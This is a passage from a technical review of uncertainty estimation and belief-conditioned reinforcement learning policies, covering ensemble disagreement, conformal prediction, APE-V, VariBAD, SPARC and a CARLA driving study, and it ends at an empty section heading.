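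In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues ran a seemingly easier test, replacing the state with random noise. Ensembles and dropout still detected the noise poorly. Deep kernel learning and PostNet, which estimate how much training data lies near an input, did very well. On photographs, however, *probly* (2026) found PostNet among the worst performers.

*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) covers harder tasks, using four simulated robots and four Atari games. For the games, the unfamiliar situations were advanced levels that the policy had never reached, which are much closer to held-out scenarios than noise is. Disagreement over actions among four networks scored between 0.40 and 0.51 on these levels. However, the ensembles had barely learned to play. They averaged 123 points in Seaquest, compared with 3,899 for an ordinary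 policy, so this result is weak evidence about ensembles of competent policies. Masksembles, a method whose sub-networks share some of their weights, played better, and its uncertainty estimates scored between 0.58 and 0.86.

The highest ensemble detection score in the study was 0.98, on a two-legged walking robot. The score was high because the policy had collapsed into a behaviour with very little variation, so almost anything else looked new. A detection score therefore means little unless the policy's reward is reported with it.

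### Faults during a landing

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on one trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through the episode and compared each detector's score with its score at the same moment of a fault-free run. This control matters because several estimates, including ensemble disagreement, rise late in an episode even without a fault, so a policy given one of them would partly be receiving a measure of elapsed time.

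Averaged over the nine faults, AUROC was 0.874 for observed prediction error, 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of detector. The best detector was almost perfect on noisy or missing sensor readings, but its AUROC was only 0.636 on a fault that altered the physics only when the main engine fired. Scores for normal and faulty moments overlapped heavily, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty moments with ensemble disagreement also flagged 64% of normal ones.

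### A slippery floor

The hardest faults to detect tend to change how the world works but not how it looks. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied such faults in a world model for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. A pretrained image encoder turns each camera frame into a set of numbers called features. The encoder is frozen (its weights stay fixed) while a second network learns to predict the next frame's features from the last three frames and the robot's actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors and measured their disagreement.

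The experiment used 200 pairs of simulated runs for each condition. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position and the same actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The experiment compared three quantities: the error in the block's predicted position, the observed error in the features (which a real robot could compute), and the disagreement.

| Change | Position error | Observed feature error | Disagreement |
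|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became almost three times worse while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery runs, so f, in the terms of the junction example, was 0.02, lower than in familiar conditions. The figures for the shove come from the moment it happened, before it could affect the predictors' input, so disagreement was unchanged, as expected. But two steps later, when the displaced block was fully visible, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise, to 1.13 times normal, came from a lighting change that had no effect on the physics.

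The encoder was not the main obstacle, since a small classifier given the same three frames could distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. But the predictors made almost no use of the block's past motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all trace of movement, prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. On the training floor, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the predictors could learn to predict the next frame almost entirely from the current frame and the action.

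Disagreement still gave some indication of error in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with position error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. The study covers one task and one world model, and its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published version. Longer training would probably change the alarm rates. The neglect of motion is harder to attribute to short training, because the published predictor shows it too.

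Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in Dreamer, a family of world models in which policies train on imagined sequences. From an unfamiliar starting state, disagreement among five predictors began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even as the robot's imagined movement diverged further from what the simulator produced for the same actions. The imagined sequences were moving back towards well-covered situations, and the model also predicted too much reward. A policy trained with this disagreement as a signal could learn that high uncertainty passes quickly and does little harm. In Khan and Šiljak's model, by contrast, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

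### Robot policies with unfamiliar inputs

Keller and colleagues obtained better results, mostly for changes visible in the input. They trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, on 379 demonstrations of ten simulated household tasks, then altered the starting situation in 17 ways. The average AUROC was 0.86 for distance in the late layer, 0.81 for the lower-compute version, and 0.80 for the two-policy ensemble.

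| Change to the starting situation | Late-layer distance | Two-policy ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Target object 75% hidden | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Reported arm position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mild image noise | 0.59 | 0.59 |

When the policy received an instruction from another task, each input was familiar and only the combination was rare. Distances computed separately for the images, the instruction and the arm's state therefore all scored 0.50, and only representations that mix the inputs detected the mismatch. In contrast, a distance computed from the arm's state alone detected the wrong arm position perfectly, but most of that signal disappeared in the estimates for the whole policy.

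These estimates were much weaker at predicting failure among ordinary starting positions. In a separate experiment, where the policies had few demonstrations of some tasks, late-layer distance predicted which starting positions of a task would lead to failure with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the ensemble. Both were good at ranking whole tasks by difficulty, but so was a count of demonstrations per task.

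### Networks that make the same mistake

Disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between networks. Suppose three networks were trained only on cars travelling at up to 12 metres per second, and all learned to predict speeds within that range. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, they predict that it will move 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 metres in the next second. Their disagreement is 0.007, lower than the 0.027 for the familiar car, although every prediction is about 8 metres too short.

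Networks that share an encoder and training data are especially prone to this. Using different encoders might help, but Khan and Šiljak doubt that it would have been enough for their ensemble. If no member uses the block's motion, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate can't reflect whether that motion is unfamiliar. They expect that training on several levels of friction would fix the problem on the slippery floor, but the next change might involve something else that was constant in training.

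Estimating uncertainty from distance to the training data does not require disagreement, but it still depends on the representation. If an encoder gives a horse nearly the same features as a parked van, the horse will appear familiar. Keller and colleagues rely on the policy's representations to separate such cases, but their method does not enforce this separation.

### Novelty is not danger

A policy needs an estimate of whether its usual action will fail, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to that. Across Keller and colleagues' perturbations, the rank correlation between how easy a change was to detect and how much it reduced the success rate was between 0.75 and 0.79. This is fairly strong, but the exceptions are large. Among changes that late-layer distance detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some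 scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

The problem gets worse when hazards are rare. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 contains a hazard, and u is high in 95% of the hazardous episodes but also in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 episodes, u is high in 95 hazardous ones and 4,995 safe ones, so only 1.9% of the episodes with high u contain a hazard. In the junction example with C = 10, slowing down is worthwhile only when the chance of a hazard is above 3.6%. The policy would therefore learn to ignore high values of u, even though u would score as excellent on most detection benchmarks.

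### Values of u beyond the training range

A very high uncertainty estimate u can also cause problems because the policy has never received such a value. Most policy networks use ReLU units, so their output is piecewise linear and continues along the last linear piece beyond the training range.

For example, suppose the uncertainty estimate u never exceeded 0.10 in training. The policy's preference for slowing over going rises to +3.0 at u = 0.08, then dips to +2.8 at u = 0.10 because of chance events in a few episodes. The dip is harmless in training because the policy slows at both values. But if the preference keeps changing at this rate above u = 0.10, it falls by 1 for every further 0.1 of u. At u = 0.5 it is −1.2, so the policy goes, even though u is five times its training maximum.

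This concern is more theoretical than observed. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that standard ReLU policies are overconfident on extreme inputs, and u is also an input, but they did not test policies that receive u. One precaution is to cap u at the highest value common in training, so that the policy responds to an extreme reading as it learned to respond to a high one. A bounded estimate such as Keller and colleagues' is not enough by itself, because if every training value is below 0.1, a reading of 0.99 is still far outside the training range.

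### What recalibration can guarantee

Developers often correct an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with outcomes on a sample of familiar cases. *Temperature scaling*, for instance, adjusts a single number that makes all of a classifier's predictions more or less confident. Good calibration on familiar cases does not reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe an earlier comparison on images and text in which the estimates got worse as the data became less like the training set. Most methods were highly confident on entirely unfamiliar data, and temperature scaling did little to reduce that confidence.

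If recalibration replaces an uncertainty estimate u with g(u), where g is any strictly increasing function, the ranking of situations doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. Disagreement was lower on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor than on the normal floor, and it would still be lower after any such recalibration.

*Conformal prediction* guarantees a limit on how often a model's error exceeds a threshold, but only for new cases from the same source as the familiar ones. For example, with 99 familiar cases, the threshold could be the 95th smallest of the model's errors on them. The error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, however bad the model is. In general, for n cases and a permitted exceedance rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error.

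The argument holds only if the new case is interchangeable with the old ones, and a held-out scenario is not. Even when rare cases come from the same source, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average, so the threshold could fail on every rare case and still achieve its promised 95%. Some versions correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration cases of types that are more common in deployment. They cannot correct for a type of scenario that has no calibration cases to reweight.

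Conformal methods can control the rate of false alarms in familiar conditions. Khan and Šiljak favour applying them to observed prediction error, as Cao and Bansal have proposed, because that error did rise when the physics changed. However, a strict threshold can delay the alarm. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for observed prediction error at the highest value from a set of fault-free runs. This detector was the best of their eight at ranking faulty moments above normal ones, but on average its alarm came 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. A policy that received the raw error as an input could react before the alarm, provided that its training had included similar values.

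Adaptive versions of conformal prediction raise or lower the threshold after each mistake, and can keep the long-run error rate near its target even as conditions change. Because they adjust only after a mistake, they offer no protection the first time a speeding car reaches the junction.

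## Policies trained to revise a belief during an episode

A policy can use a single number, such as ensemble disagreement, to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, but the number doesn't indicate how to respond. A belief gives the probability of specific possibilities, such as whether a driver is speeding, so a policy that receives one can learn to change its plan during an episode as the belief changes.

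### Linked policies without an uncertainty input

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues turned their epistemic POMDP into an algorithm called LEEP. It is a useful baseline because its training takes uncertainty into account without giving the policy an estimate of it. LEEP makes four overlapping sets of levels by sampling randomly, with replacement, from a game's training levels. With 200 draws from 200 levels, each set contains about 127 different levels. A separate policy trains on each set, so each policy misses some levels that the others encounter.

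LEEP then links the four policies through a combined policy. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales the results to add up to one:

π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σₐ′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′|s)

During training, each policy receives the reward from its own levels minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

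Suppose three of the four policies go left at a fork in a maze with probability 0.9, and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability for each direction is 0.9, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. Averaging the four policies would instead send it left 70% of the time. At a fork where all four go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree than where they agree, much as the theory recommends, although its only input is the picture of the maze.

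Ghosh and colleagues prove that a closely related objective yields the best memoryless policy for the resampled environments if α is large enough. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the theorem requires an α of about 3,500. The experiments used an α of 1, so the proof motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee its results.

LEEP had higher test returns than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, Bigfish. Both algorithms trained on 200 levels of each game with the same total amount of experience, and the results were averaged over five training runs. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was lower than that of its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

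In ablations of LEEP, four policies trained without the penalty still did better than PPO, but not as well as the full algorithm. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest also lowered test returns. Distral, an earlier method with a similar structure, sped up learning on the training levels without improving test returns. So some of the benefit came from having several policies and the rest from the way LEEP linked them. If a policy with a belief input generalises better than PPO, training on resampled scenarios might achieve the same result without that input.

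### A belief over value functions

LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it behaves the same way on its tenth visit to a fork as on its first. APE-V, a 2022 algorithm by Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, adds a belief that the agent revises during an episode. It is designed for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try out actions during training.

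Adapting during an episode can provably make a large difference. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from each end, and the exit is equally likely to be at either end. The best adaptive policy walks to one end and, if it finds no exit, walks back to the other. This takes either n or 3n steps, so the average is 2n. A policy that depends only on the agent's position can't do this, because it would need to go right at a given spot on the way out and left at the same spot on the way back. Any such policy takes at least about n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, that is at least about 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the adaptive policy.

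Here too, a policy can use a belief in place of the whole history. The belief only has to record how much more or less likely each possible environment has become since the episode began.

APE-V represents each possible environment by a *value function* Qₖ(s,b,a), a network that predicts the return from taking action a in state s with belief b. This is easier than modelling each environment in full. The belief b is a list of n weights, one per value function, which start at 1/n and always sum to one. The policy π(a|s,b) learns to choose actions with a high weighted average value, Σ bₖQₖ(s,b,a).

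After each action, the agent compares every value function's prediction with what happened. The error for value function k is

δₖ = Qₖ(s,b,a) − [r + γQₖ(s′,b,a′)]

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the next action. (The algorithm averages over the actions the policy might take next.) The new weights are

b′ₖ = bₖ exp(−δₖ²) / Σⱼ bⱼ exp(−δⱼ²)

so a value function with a large error loses weight to the others.

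In training, the algorithm picks a recorded transition and, separately, a random belief b. It calculates the revised belief b′ and adjusts each value function towards r + γQₖ(s′,b′,a′). Because this target contains b′, the value functions learn the value of finding something out and then acting on it. The random beliefs include near certainty about each value function. At test time, the networks stay fixed and only b changes.

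### One update at a locked door

The first test of APE-V took place in a simulated room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. The agent sees a photograph of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a lorry, and the type of vehicle indicates which door is unlocked. The agent has 50 steps to get out. It may misread a photograph it has not seen before.

A smaller, invented version shows how the update works. There are two doors, A and B, and two value functions, the first for the case where A is unlocked and the second for the case where B is. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the agent is at door A, three steps from leaving through B. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the value functions ignore b and assume the best action at every later step.

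If the agent pushes door A, the first value function predicts a return of −1, because the agent leaves at once. The second predicts −4, for one wasted push and three steps to leave through B. If the agent sets off towards B, both predict −3. The first value function predicts this because the agent would step away, step back and leave through A.

With equal weights, pushing A has an average value of −2.5, so the agent pushes it. The door is locked, and the agent receives a reward of −1 and stays where it was. The first value function now implies a return of −1 − 1 = −2 but had predicted −1, so its error is 1. The second implies −1 − 3 = −4, as it had predicted, so its error is 0. The weights become proportional to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and 1, or 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling.

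| | Push door A | Walk towards door B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value before the push (weights 0.50 and 0.50) | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Average value after the push (weights 0.27 and 0.73) | −3.2 | −3.0 |

The agent therefore walks to B. If the weights had stayed equal, it would have kept pushing door A until time ran out.

These weights are not calibrated probabilities. If the penalty per step were 3 instead of 1, the first value function's squared error would be 9, and its weight would drop to about 0.01% after the same failed push. This would greatly increase the certainty of the belief even though the evidence was no stronger.

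### How much the belief helped

APE-V had the highest success rate in the full version of the task, which used five value functions. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues compared it with an agent that averaged the value functions and never revised the weights. The averaging agent did worse when most of the value functions were wrong about the photograph, while APE-V often succeeded when only one was right.

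A conservative agent, which ranked each action by its average value minus a multiple of the spread, did worse than an agent with a single value function. It often stood still without trying any door. Suppose two value functions rate "right" at 10 and 2, "up" at 2 and 10, and "stay" at 3 and 3. The averages are 6, 6 and 3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2, 2 and 3, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it stays again.

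To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of training with it, the researchers also trained the value functions without a belief input and revised the weights only at test time. This improved the success rate greatly, but not as much as the full algorithm did. Most of the benefit therefore came from reweighting the value functions by a fixed rule, which doesn't require a policy that has learned to use b. Training with b made the agent somewhat better at planning its search. The full APE-V agent tended to try nearby doors first, while the agent that adapted only at test time tried doors in order of likelihood, so it walked more.

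The second test used Procgen mazes absent from the training data. The recorded experience covered every position in the training mazes, so the uncertainty came entirely from the new layouts and textures. The table shows the share of new mazes each agent solved, averaged over four training runs.

| | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One value function | 24% ± 2 | 75% ± 3 |
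| Conservative ensemble | 23% ± 2 | 75% ± 4 |
| APE-V | 31% ± 4 | 79% ± 4 |

With 200 mazes, the gain of seven percentage points is only just larger than the error ranges. With 1,000 mazes, the ranges overlap, so the gain of four points could be due to chance. Adding 800 training mazes raised the plain agent's success rate by 51 points, far more than adding a belief did. APE-V used only two value functions in the mazes, so a larger ensemble might have done better. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so they are new samples of a familiar type, not held-out rare scenarios.

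APE-V's gains were small on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks that includes simulated walking robots. On a two-legged robot, it scored 90.3, compared with 87.9 for SAC-N, a conservative method built on the same kind of value functions. On a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 98.5, below SAC-N's 101.8. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues suggest that these datasets don't leave the agent with several distinct explanations to choose between. A belief can't help much if every value function recommends nearly the same action.

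### Full beliefs and single guesses

The idea of giving a policy a belief is much older than APE-V. In a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, the state is the pair (s,b), so the best policy automatically accounts for both the benefits and the drawbacks of gathering information. Computing that policy exactly is impractical for all but the smallest problems, and since about 2018 researchers have approximated it with neural networks.

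A policy could instead receive only a best guess about its environment, with no indication of how reliable the guess is. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018) compared the two options in *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible environment after every step. One policy received all of these probabilities, and another received only the most likely environment.

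The full belief was clearly better in two tasks where the agent had to take extra actions to gather information. One was Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. In the usual version, opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with 85% probability, so opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the left, the probability is 97% and the expected reward is +6.7. The best guess is "left" both times, so a policy that receives only the guess can't tell when it has listened enough.

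In the other tasks, including several simulated robots with unknown physical properties, the single guess did about as well. A robot learns how heavy its legs are by walking, so it doesn't need to seek that information. Lee and colleagues report only the best of several training runs for each method, which may hide unreliable training. Their calculation also requires a known model of every possible environment, which is realistic for a puzzle but not for road traffic.

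*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) replaced that calculation with a learned one. A recurrent network, which has memory, reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of a few numbers that describe the current task. During training, another network has to predict the entire episode from those numbers, including the part that hasn't happened yet, so the numbers must capture how the environment works. The policy receives both the means and the standard deviations, so it can learn to explore while the standard deviations are large and stop once they shrink.

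VariBAD was tested on a grid with a hidden goal. The agent had six attempts of 15 steps each, and the goal stayed in the same place. A perfect Bayesian agent searches the possible cells systematically and goes straight to the goal from the second attempt, while VariBAD did so from the third. An older method, *posterior sampling*, picks one possible location at random, goes there by the shortest route, and then picks another. It needed all six attempts because it kept crossing cells it had already ruled out. The test goals came from the same distribution as the training goals, so the experiment demonstrates efficient searching but not generalisation to a new type of task.

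### Explicit beliefs against memory

By 2021, there was good evidence that policies with memory can often perform well without an explicit belief. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) carefully tuned an ordinary recurrent policy and tested it on 21 environments from the papers on six more specialised methods. In 18 of those environments, it learned faster and reached higher final performance than the specialised methods. Earlier studies had found that recurrent policies did worse, but poor tuning may explain much of that difference.

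Later results were more mixed. In *ContraBAR*, Choshen and Tamar (2023) trained a network to summarise the agent's history by learning to distinguish what happened next from events in other episodes. Their agent performed about as well as VariBAD on six simulated robot tasks, and about as well as Ni and colleagues' recurrent policy on the four for which that policy had results. With image inputs, it did slightly worse than a recurrent policy on one task and much better on two others.

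The summary contained a belief, although it did not consist of probabilities. Choshen and Tamar trained a small classifier to predict the position of a hidden goal from the summary. At first, the classifier's predictions were spread evenly over every possible position. They then dropped to zero wherever the agent had already looked, and settled on one position when the agent found the goal. An input can therefore convey uncertainty to a policy without being labelled as an uncertainty estimate.

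The strongest recent evidence for an explicit input concerns estimates of physical properties. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate recurrent network to DreamerV2, a world model with memory, to estimate hidden quantities such as friction or the mass of a ball. Both the world model and the policy receive these estimates. The average score over five tasks rose from 473 to 669. The largest gain, from 168 to 555, was in a task that involved sorting heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right.

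DreamerV2's memory could have contained the same information, so the result supports the argument that an input can help by making information easier to use. But one simplified version, which estimated the hidden quantities from DreamerV2's existing memory and passed them to the policy, averaged 473, the same as DreamerV2 without estimates. The score improved only when a separate network made the estimates and both the policy and the world model received them.

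Byrd and colleagues report three training runs per method. On a throwing task, SAC, a standard algorithm with no world model, scored 946 points to their method's 789. They don't report tests with masses or friction outside the training ranges. More importantly, the policy receives an estimate of the mass but no measure of how reliable that estimate is.

These studies therefore leave it unclear whether explicit uncertainty is better than memory alone. The comparison by Lee and colleagues isolates the value of a full belief over a best guess, but it doesn't include a policy with memory. Ni and colleagues include memory, but compare whole algorithms that differ in many other ways. PrivilegedDreamer adds an explicit estimate to memory, but not the uncertainty of that estimate. A direct test would be to train VariBAD's policy once with the means and standard deviations and once with only the means,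 then compare both with an equally well-tuned recurrent policy.

### Unseen cars and slippery surfaces

Two recent studies come closer to testing held-out scenarios. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, used the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features including mass, size and engine type. They trained the policies on the most ordinary 80% and tested them on the other 20%, about 100 cars.

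SPARC trains two policies together. The first receives the car's true features and compresses them into a short code. The second learns to produce the same code from the last 50 observations and actions, so it infers the kind of car from how the car behaves. Only the second policy races in the test. The code is a single estimate, with no measure of uncertainty.

The table shows the share of unseen cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs. RMA is an earlier method that trains the two policies one after the other.

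| | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95% | 82% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| RMA | 97% | 78% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Observation and true car features | 91% | 90% | 85% |

SPARC did at least as well as the other methods without access to the true features. Simply adding history to the input did not consistently help, so memory seems to have been useful only with the extra training signal.

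The last row shows a risk of any kind of conditioning. Its policy is the same as the first row's but also receives an accurate description of the car. That extra input helped on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre track, but made the policy less reliable with unseen cars on the other two tracks. On Catalunya Rallycross, the policy with the true features completed a lap with every training car but only 85% of the unseen ones. The unseen cars' feature values were correct but unlike any in training, so the network had never learned how to respond to them. An accurate uncertainty estimate could cause the same problem if it rose far above its training range.

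The result was less worrying when Grooten and colleagues varied one car's power and mass instead. They trained on values between 75% and 125% of normal and tested on 50% to 150%. The policy with the true values completed a lap in 99.3% of the unfamiliar settings, compared with 99.9% for SPARC and 98.8% for the policy with only the current observation. Extrapolation may have been harder with the car descriptions because they contained many features at once.

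*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. A behavioural foundation model learns from recorded movement without rewards, and can then produce a policy for whatever reward function it receives. The standard version mixes up environments that work differently. If a doorway was on the left in some training layouts and on the right in others, the model may head for the wall between them.

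In this method, the agent first moves at random in the new environment. A network turns this experience into a vector describing how the environment works, and the policy receives the vector as an input. In one simulated task, friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the test. The average score on the slippery test surfaces rose from 0.20 without the vector to 0.45 with it. A second version, which also keeps the policies for different environments further apart, scored 0.55. A policy that received a label identifying each training environment scored 0.95 in training and zero in the test, because no training label applied to the new surfaces.

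These gains are substantial, and they involve a type of change that ensemble disagreement can fail to detect, as it did on the slippery floor in the earlier block-pushing experiment. Bobrin and colleagues call the vector a belief, but it contains no separate measure of confidence, and the policy doesn't revise it during the task. The method also depends on the initial movement being informative, and the researchers acknowledge that random exploration could fail in more complex environments.

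### When the first mistake is survivable

Revising a belief helps only if the evidence arrives while the agent can still use it. Suppose an agent's first choice is right 90% of the time. At a locked door, a wrong choice wastes a few steps, so an agent that learns from the mistake can still get out in nearly every episode. But an agent crossing a junction will collide in 10% of episodes whether or not it has a belief, because it learns that its choice was wrong only when it collides.

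But suppose that watching one more vehicle pass reveals the danger in 80% of dangerous cases and never gives a false alarm. An agent that waits and then goes only if it sees no danger collides in 2% of episodes instead of 10%.

Whether an agent has time to wait depends on the scene. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second comes into view 50 metres away, an agent that makes four decisions a second has ten decisions before the car arrives. If the car emerges from behind a lorry 10 metres away, the agent has two. It needs both decisions to measure the car's speed, so the revised belief may be accurate but come too late to act on.

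In most of the experiments on belief revision, an early mistake does little harm. VariBAD's agent returns to the start of the grid after each attempt, with the goal still in the same place. None of the five PrivilegedDreamer tasks can end early, so an agent that starts poorly loses only some reward. Bobrin and colleagues' agent moves at random before its task begins, which would be unacceptable for a car in traffic. In APE-V's side-street example, the driver is assumed to be able to turn back. The racing experiment is the most demanding, because a car that makes a serious mistake may never finish its lap. Even there, the policy can learn how a car handles on an easy stretch before it reaches a difficult corner.

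*One-shot* problems, in which the hidden features of the environment change at the start of every episode, are closer to what a car faces at a junction. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) studies these problems. What the agent learns from a failed episode doesn't help in the next one, so it has to gather information and use it within a single attempt.

In theory, a Bayes-adaptive policy already accounts for the risk of fatal mistakes. It explores only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, so it would watch from a safe distance if probing could cause a crash. To learn this behaviour, however, it needs training episodes in which rushing leads to crashes and watching reveals the danger. When the experimenter holds out an entire scenario type, the policy has to rely on what it learned from similar hazards elsewhere in training.

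The belief also has to include a possibility close to the truth. APE-V could recover at the locked doors if at least one of its five value functions had classified the photograph correctly. If all five overestimate the safety of pulling out in front of a speeding car, no reweighting will favour waiting, and the first large prediction error will come from the crash.

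## Policies told how reliable their perception and predictions are

The simplest form of uncertainty conditioning only adds a flag or a number to the observation. It doesn't need the set of possible environments, or the rule for revising their weights, that using a belief requires. It is also the easiest form to test, because researchers can train the same policy with and without the extra input.

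### Driving with cars missing from the image

Grabowsky and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the driving simulator CARLA. The policy controls the accelerator and brake of a car on a straight 150-metre stretch of road, behind two cars that occasionally brake. It has 7,500 time steps to reach the end. Each metre of progress earns between 3 and 5 points, with more for early progress, and finishing earns another 100. An episode ends with a penalty of 50 points if the car collides, runs out of time, or covers less than three metres in its first 500 steps.

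The experimenters can delete other cars from the policy's image while leaving them on the road. They delete the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all three. In the training mixture, they pick one of these deletions or the correct image at random, keep it for 50 to 400 steps, then pick again.

Grabowsky and colleagues trained three policies: one on correct images without the four-number code, one on faulty images without it (the unconditioned policy), and one on faulty images with it (the conditioned policy). They didn't train a policy on correct images with the code. The unconditioned and conditioned policies differ only in whether they receive the code, so comparing them isolates its effect. The table shows the share of 60 test episodes that each policy completed.

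| Cars missing from the image | Trained on correct images | Unconditioned | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest car ahead | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All other cars | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Changing mixture, as in training | 0% | 58% | 33% |

The conditioned policy completed fewer episodes in every test. In the mixture, it completed 20 episodes and the unconditioned policy completed 35, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the test episodes. But the results in each column come from a single trained policy, so another training run might have given a different result.

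The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the conditioned policy generally accomplishes its task faster. In the mixture, its episodes averaged 2,516 steps, compared with 3,818 for the unconditioned policy. However, collisions also shorten episodes. The shortest episodes in the study, at 327 steps, occurred when the policy trained on correct images was tested with the nearest car missing from its images, because it drove into that car after about 44 metres.

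The conditioned policy drove faster. It covered about a third more ground per step, braked 57% of the time instead of 70%, and stayed 29 metres behind the car in front instead of 38. It also responded to the code. In one example episode, it moved up to within 10 to 15 metres of the car in front when only the car behind was missing from the image, and gradually dropped back when a car ahead disappeared.

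The conditioned policy was faster than the unconditioned one, and it also collided more often. Grabowsky and colleagues don't separate collisions from timeouts, but their means and standard deviations limit how many episodes can have been timeouts. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a share s²/(s² + d²) of a set of values with standard deviation s can lie d or more above the mean. The conditioned policy's episodes in the mixture had a standard deviation of 1,799 steps, and a timeout is 4,984 steps above their mean, so at most 11.5% of the episodes, or six out of 60, can have been timeouts. The same calculation for distance shows that the policy failed to get moving in at most three episodes. It finished 20 episodes, so it must have collided in at least 31. The unconditioned policy failed only 25 times in total.

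The contrast is sharper when all the other cars are missing. The unconditioned policy's episodes then averaged 7,415 steps, so it crept along until time ran out in nearly all of them. The conditioned policy collided in at least 11 of its 60 episodes.

The reward explains part of this. A collision and a timeout carried the same 50-point penalty (C = 0 in the junction example), so the policy had no incentive in training to wait rather than crash. With all the other cars missing, the conditioned policy earned about twice as much reward as the unconditioned one because it travelled 80 metres before failing, compared with 46.

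In the mixture, the conditioned policy earned 16% less than the unconditioned one, and the reward doesn't explain this difference. A policy that receives the code can always ignore it, so the best achievable return is at least as high with the code as without it. The shortfall must have come from training, which lasted two million time steps. The experiment shows that adding a correct and relevant input can lower a policy's return in practice, but it provides little evidence about what a fully trained policy would do with the same code.

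The code indicates that a car ahead is missing from the image, but not how far away the car is. In the mixture, the car reappears after a while, so a policy can slow down and wait. When the car stays missing for the whole episode, waiting does not help, which may be why almost no episode succeeded in those tests.

Grabowsky and colleagues included every deletion in the training mixture, so their study tests only familiar faults. The format of the code would also make a held-out test difficult, because each deletion has its own input, and a deletion absent from training would switch on an input that had always been zero. A single input for the number of missing cars might work better, because a policy that had learned to slow down for one missing car and slow down more for two could extrapolate to three.

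### When the estimate can be wrong

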